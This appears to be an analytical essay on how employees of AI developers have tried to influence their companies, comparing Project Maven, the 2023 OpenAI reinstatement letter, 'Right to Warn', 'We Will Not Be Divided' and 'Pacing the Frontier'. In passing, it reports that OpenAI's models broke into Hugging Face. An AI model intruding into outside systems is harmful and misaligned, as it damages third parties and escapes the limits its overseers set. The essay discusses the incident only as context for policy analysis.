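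In Abdalla's database of collective action by technology workers, the number of cases peaked in the late 2010s and then fell. The fall is uncertain, since newspapers may have lost interest in reporting such cases. Only about 40% of the cases in another database of this kind also appear in Abdalla's. Abdalla also thinks that successes have become rarer, partly because companies now retaliate more and sign contracts that staff pressure can't cancel.

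Abdalla also asked people who had taken part in such action to compare 37 tactics. They generally rated more effective tactics as riskier (a correlation of 0.58). They thought resigning in protest achieved much more than leaving quietly and was only slightly riskier. These ratings are activists' impressions, and only five people completed the full exercise.

Employees who organise also face risks less severe than dismissal. Organisers interviewed for *Weaving Privacy and Power* (2022) described colleagues who got bad performance reviews after joining a campaign, although their work had not changed. Some organisers feared that their co-workers would resent them, and one knew that colleagues were complaining about the organisers in a private chat channel.

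Forming a union would give staff more protection, but few have done it. Emily Mazo, who studies technology workers at Columbia University, told Bansal that just under 6% of the industry's private-sector workers belong to one. Sum, Konvicka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 44 organisers at 28 American workplaces for *The Future of Tech Labor* and found that unstable, fragmented jobs made it hard to organise. American law also makes this harder, because a union usually has to win a majority vote at a single company. Staff at AI developers have mostly written open letters instead. A letter needs no majority and takes only a few days to arrange, but an employer has no duty to negotiate with its signers.

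Idealism may still lead to more durable organisation. Tan, Luka and Mazo (*Unlikely Organizers*, 2025) found that when technology workers protested over social issues, labour activism became more likely at the same company six months to a year later. They argue that professionals first act because they want their work to benefit society, that acting together creates solidarity, and that professionals learn from the resulting conflict with managers that they need power of their own.

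Google DeepMind's British staff may be following this path. In May 2026 they voted to unionise to fight the military use of the company's AI, according to Bansal. That month, Meta's staff began a petition against the collection of data from their computers to train AI models. It gathered more than 1,600 signatures, and Meta agreed to let employees pause the collection for up to 30 minutes at a time.

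### Six attempts compared

The table lists six attempts by AI developers' staff to influence a decision. The risk entries are judgements based on whom the signers opposed and how many gave their names.

| Episode | Demand | Share of staff | Did leaders agree? | Risk to signers | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project Maven, 2018 | Google should leave a Pentagon drone project | About 3.5% of Google | No | Moderate | Google let the contract lapse |
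| OpenAI staff letter, November 2023 | The board should resign and reinstate Sam Altman | At least 90% of OpenAI | Executives did, the board did not | Low, and perhaps lower than not signing | Altman returned and most of the directors left |
| "Right to Warn", June 2024 | AI companies should let staff warn the public | About 0.5% of OpenAI at most | Only in part | High | New policies met some of the demands |
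| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Google and OpenAI should refuse the Pentagon's terms | About 2% of OpenAI | In part | Moderate | OpenAI made its own deal, then tightened the wording |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | The US government should help develop ways to slow AI | About 10% of Anthropic and 8% of OpenAI | Yes | Low | Companies endorsed it, with no international agreement so far |
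| Greg Brockman's donation, September 2026 | Criticism of a political group he funded | Unknown | Not at first | Some, since critics spoke openly | He dropped a planned $25 million gift |

Efforts backed by a larger share of staff did not reliably get better results. At Google, 3.5% of staff was enough to end a contract, while the much larger share who signed "Pacing the Frontier" did not ask their own employers for anything. The 2023 OpenAI letter had by far the most support and succeeded fastest, but almost every executive sided with its signers.

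### Project Maven

Under Project Maven, Google was helping the Pentagon use AI to analyse drone footage. Employees leaked information about the project to journalists and, after the press reported it, signed an open letter against the project, according to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*. About 3,000 had signed by April 2018, when Google's parent company employed roughly 85,000 people. About a dozen reportedly resigned.

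In June Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published its AI principles. In October it withdrew from bidding for a large Pentagon cloud contract. Google's leaders had opposed the protesters' demand and then met it, which makes this the clearest success of the six.

Belfield analyses the dispute using the idea of a veto player, someone whose agreement is necessary for a change. Google's managers and the Pentagon seem to have thought that only they had to agree. But Google also needed engineers willing to do the work, so the engineers had a veto too.

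Respecting the employees' veto cost Google little. The contract was reportedly worth about $9 million at first, a very small sum for Google, although the company hoped for much more military business later. Google could also let the contract expire instead of breaking it. Losing a few dozen leading AI researchers could easily have cost more.

The victory did not last, since Google withdrew its pledge on weapons in 2025. Staff also had to organise again within months of winning, this time against Dragonfly, the censored search engine that led Jack Poulson to resign. In an email that Belfield quotes, two of the organisers wrote that fighting one project after another was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". Employees have to run each new campaign on top of their jobs, and leaders can wait for them to tire.

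If Abdalla is right about the newer contracts, the timing of a protest matters more now than it did in 2018. Employees' veto is most useful before a company signs. Once the company has promised a customer that staff protests won't end the work, engineers can still refuse to do it, but the company will face a penalty if it gives in.

### The letter that brought Altman back

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. Three days later, employees published a letter demanding that the directors reinstate him and resign. They said they might otherwise follow him to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them all. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. Altman was back within five days of his dismissal, and three of the four remaining directors left the board.

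The employees' influence came almost entirely from their bargaining power. If they had left, the board would have controlled a company with hardly anyone in it. Microsoft's offer to match their pay meant that they would have lost much less by leaving. The threat did not have to be entirely sincere to work, and Business Insider later reported that few of them wanted to work for Microsoft.

Many signers also had a good financial reason to want Altman back, whatever they thought of him. OpenAI was arranging a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion, and his dismissal put the sale in doubt. If the crisis cut the chance of a sale from 90% to 40%, the expected proceeds for an employee hoping to sell $2 million of shares would fall by $1 million.

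Some staff felt pressured to sign, according to Business Insider, which reported that longtime employees telephoned colleagues late at night to urge them to do so. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed the following April, has said that he was among the few who did not sign and that there was pressure to sign. This kind of pressure grows with the number of signatures, because people who haven't signed are hard to notice when 50 out of 770 have signed and easy to identify when 700 have.

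The letter is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI's staff were willing to challenge their leaders. The staff defied the directors, who had the highest legal authority in the company, but they did so alongside the executives who set their pay and judged their work. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed.

The dispute also set OpenAI's mission against the company's survival more sharply than anything else in its history. The signers complained that the board had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The directors could have been right, since OpenAI was then a nonprofit whose duty was to humanity, not its investors. Almost everyone who worked there took the statement as proof that the directors were unfit to serve. Some signers may sincerely have believed that humanity would be worse off without OpenAI, but loyalty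 to Altman or their colleagues, or concern for the value of their shares, would have led them to sign the same letter.

### Two letters that asked for more

In June 2024, 11 current or former OpenAI employees and two people who had worked at Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism over risks, set up anonymous ways to report concerns to the board, regulators and independent experts, and support a culture of open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish people who went public with confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

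The four signers who still worked at OpenAI all stayed anonymous. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any company who signed by name. The others' anonymity is better evidence of how dangerous dissent felt than anything the signers could have written, especially because OpenAI had released most former staff from its exit agreements less than two weeks earlier.

The letter's thirteen signatories, most of whom had already left, could not threaten to stop OpenAI's work, so they relied on publicity and lawmakers. OpenAI's whistleblowing policy, published four months later, and California's SB 53, passed the following year, met some of their demands. The letter may have helped, but the scandal over the exit agreements had already put the company under pressure. No frontier developer is known to have accepted the last demand, which would have required the companies to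 give up the most control.

"We Will Not Be Divided" is a letter that employees of Google and OpenAI published in response to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon threatened to label the company a supply chain risk. The employees then asked their own leaders to refuse the same demands. They argued that the government was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the others would give in.

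Hundreds of people at Google and roughly 100 at OpenAI signed. Altman had said he shared Anthropic's limits, but within hours of the Pentagon's deadline, OpenAI announced its own agreement. He said it contained the same protections, though critics doubted this. A few days later, the company added clearer wording against domestic surveillance, and Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

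The signers wanted the companies to stand together, but the companies did not. The signers may have helped improve the contract, though the public was also loudly critical. They probably failed to unite the companies because the Pentagon could do more harm to OpenAI than 2% of its staff could. The signers had also not threatened to resign as a group.

At Anthropic, the leaders and most of the outspoken staff agreed, so the company's refusal doesn't show which group had more influence. Curi reports that researchers later complicated the company's efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. If so, they were holding back leaders who wanted an agreement, which would be stronger evidence of influence than a letter supporting a decision already made. But Curi doesn't describe what the researchers did.

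### Who signed "Pacing the Frontier"

A week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several rival companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warned that AI that automates AI research could develop faster than people can understand or control. It asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing that work.

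The signers did not ask any company to slow down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes the policy analyst Peter Wildeford, who had spoken to many signers and said they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. A company that slows down alone may lose to less careful rivals, so even an employee who wanted her employer to stop could sensibly appeal to the government instead.

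Andrew Trask calculated the share of staff who had signed by the evening of 28 July, the day of publication. Mowshowitz reproduces the results in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Trask counted signatures by searching the statement's website for each company's name, and took employee numbers from LinkedIn, where people list their own employers. The last two columns of the table use headcounts from news reports for OpenAI in July and for Anthropic at its listing in November.

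| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Rate | Reported staff | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | 5,300 | 10.3% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | 4,500 | 7.8% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | No comparable figure | Unknown |

Using reported headcounts instead of LinkedIn's more than doubles OpenAI's signing rate but makes little difference to Anthropic's. Anthropic's staff were three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's on the LinkedIn figures, but only about a third more likely on the reported ones. LinkedIn probably overstates OpenAI's workforce, because contractors and former employees can list the company. Anthropic was growing quickly, so it may have had fewer than 5,300 employees in July, which would make its true rate a little higher than 10.3%.

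Google's rate is the least reliable. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list that day. It labels these signers "Google", and they include people in its cloud business as well as DeepMind researchers. Dividing their number by DeepMind's headcount would give too high a rate. Dividing it by the roughly 190,000 people who work for Google's parent company gives about 0.1%, which is far too low, since most of those people have nothing to do with frontier AI.

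The rates also don't come from a random sample of employees. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people, and many more than 4% of the best-known researchers signed. Some signers weren't researchers, including a recruiter and an account executive at Anthropic. Hardly anyone from xAI seems to have signed, but it isn't clear whether its staff disagreed, were afraid or never heard from the organisers.

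Of the 1,134 signatories on akrolsmir's copy, 267 (24%) were anonymous, a surprisingly large share for a statement that chief scientists had signed by name. Some may have feared their managers. Others may have wanted to avoid journalists, protect a visa application or keep their politics private, and those who signed early may not have known that their employers would approve.

### What an endorsed letter can measure

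The statement's signers included Dario Amodei, several other Anthropic co-founders, and OpenAI's chief scientist, chief research officer and head of safety. Both companies endorsed it. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language.

An employee who signs such a statement is agreeing with her leaders, so we can't tell from her signature whether she would be brave enough to oppose them. A careerist who thought the statement was nonsense might also have signed, to be on the same list as the people who decide her promotion.

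A company might have 1,000 employees, 100 of whom would oppose their leaders in public. If the leaders dislike a letter, perhaps only 40 people sign it, all from those 100. If the leaders endorse a different letter, perhaps 100 employees sign, 10 of whom are potential dissenters. The endorsed letter has more than twice as many signatures but only a quarter as many potential dissenters.

Nobody could have predicted from the names on the real list who would break with their company. Jacob Coxon signed the same statement as Amodei and resigned in protest six weeks later. Evan Hubinger also signed, and he stayed. Jasmine Wang signed alongside OpenAI's head of safety, and OpenAI dismissed her about two months later.

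The signers also disagreed with one another. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. His colleague Dean Ball did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Mowshowitz argues that the organisers chose their words well, because a more explicit statement would have lost important signers. Nate Soares, who runs a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, replied that the wording played down a real chance that AI destroys civilisation. Both can be right, because weakening a demand brings in more signers but also makes it easier for leaders to agree without changing anything.

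Still, an endorsed letter can make later dissent easier. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* partly because it helps to establish common knowledge. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does. A researcher at OpenAI who thinks development is too fast can now point to the signature of the company's chief scientist, whereas before July she might have worried that nobody else in the room agreed with her.

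By endorsing the statement, the companies also took a public position, though they committed to very little. In October, Mowshowitz interpreted Anthropic's filing for its public listing to mean that the company would not pace the frontier on its own. At the end of November, Anthropic announced some delays it would make alone. By then Coxon had resigned, several colleagues had backed him, and Anthropic's models had improved further, so the July signatures can be only part of the reason.

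### Do researchers now shape company policy?

On 30 September 2026, the New York Times reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had scrapped a plan to give another $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that favours the AI industry. Some OpenAI researchers had openly criticised the group. Curi treats this as one of several signs that a small number of elite researchers have extraordinary influence over their companies. OpenAI had also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill that would require independent audits.

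Researchers have an interest in claiming the credit, so accounts from people without that interest are better evidence. An investor in OpenAI told Curi that chief executives must take safety seriously and embrace regulation if they want to keep their best researchers. The investor, who has money at stake, was making Belfield's argument about scarce skills. A source close to the Trump administration complained that the researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy, though that source may have found it easier to blame the staff than to accept that OpenAI's leaders had changed their minds. A White House official disagreed and called the company an incredible partner.

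OpenAI says its policy depends on what it sees in its technology. This is plausible, because the Hugging Face attack gave its leaders a strong reason to reconsider, whatever their staff thought. The explanation also suits the company, since no chief executive wants investors or governments to think that employees are in charge. But it overlaps with the account that credits employees, because leaders learn what the technology can do largely from their researchers, who can influence policy by choosing which results to emphasise.

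Public opinion is another possible explanation. People close to the companies told Curi that executives had adapted to a growing political backlash. Once they saw some regulation as inevitable, they concentrated on getting rules they could accept. A company with that strategy might support a transparency bill even if its researchers had never mentioned one.

Brockman's decision was also an easy concession. He kept $25 million, and his earlier donation had already had whatever effect it would have. He gave up some political influence but did not delay a model or lose a customer. In the same week, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, so its willingness to compromise on politics did not extend to letting staff decide what outsiders could know.

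The researchers' power would be easier to judge from cases in which other powerful groups wanted the opposite of what they did. On the state bills, worried researchers and a worried public were pushing OpenAI in the same direction. In February, some of OpenAI's staff wanted it to refuse the Pentagon's terms, but the government wanted a deal, and OpenAI made the deal. Google's managers gave up Project Maven against the Pentagon's wishes in 2018, but the contract was small, and they have since withdrawn the promise they made at the time.
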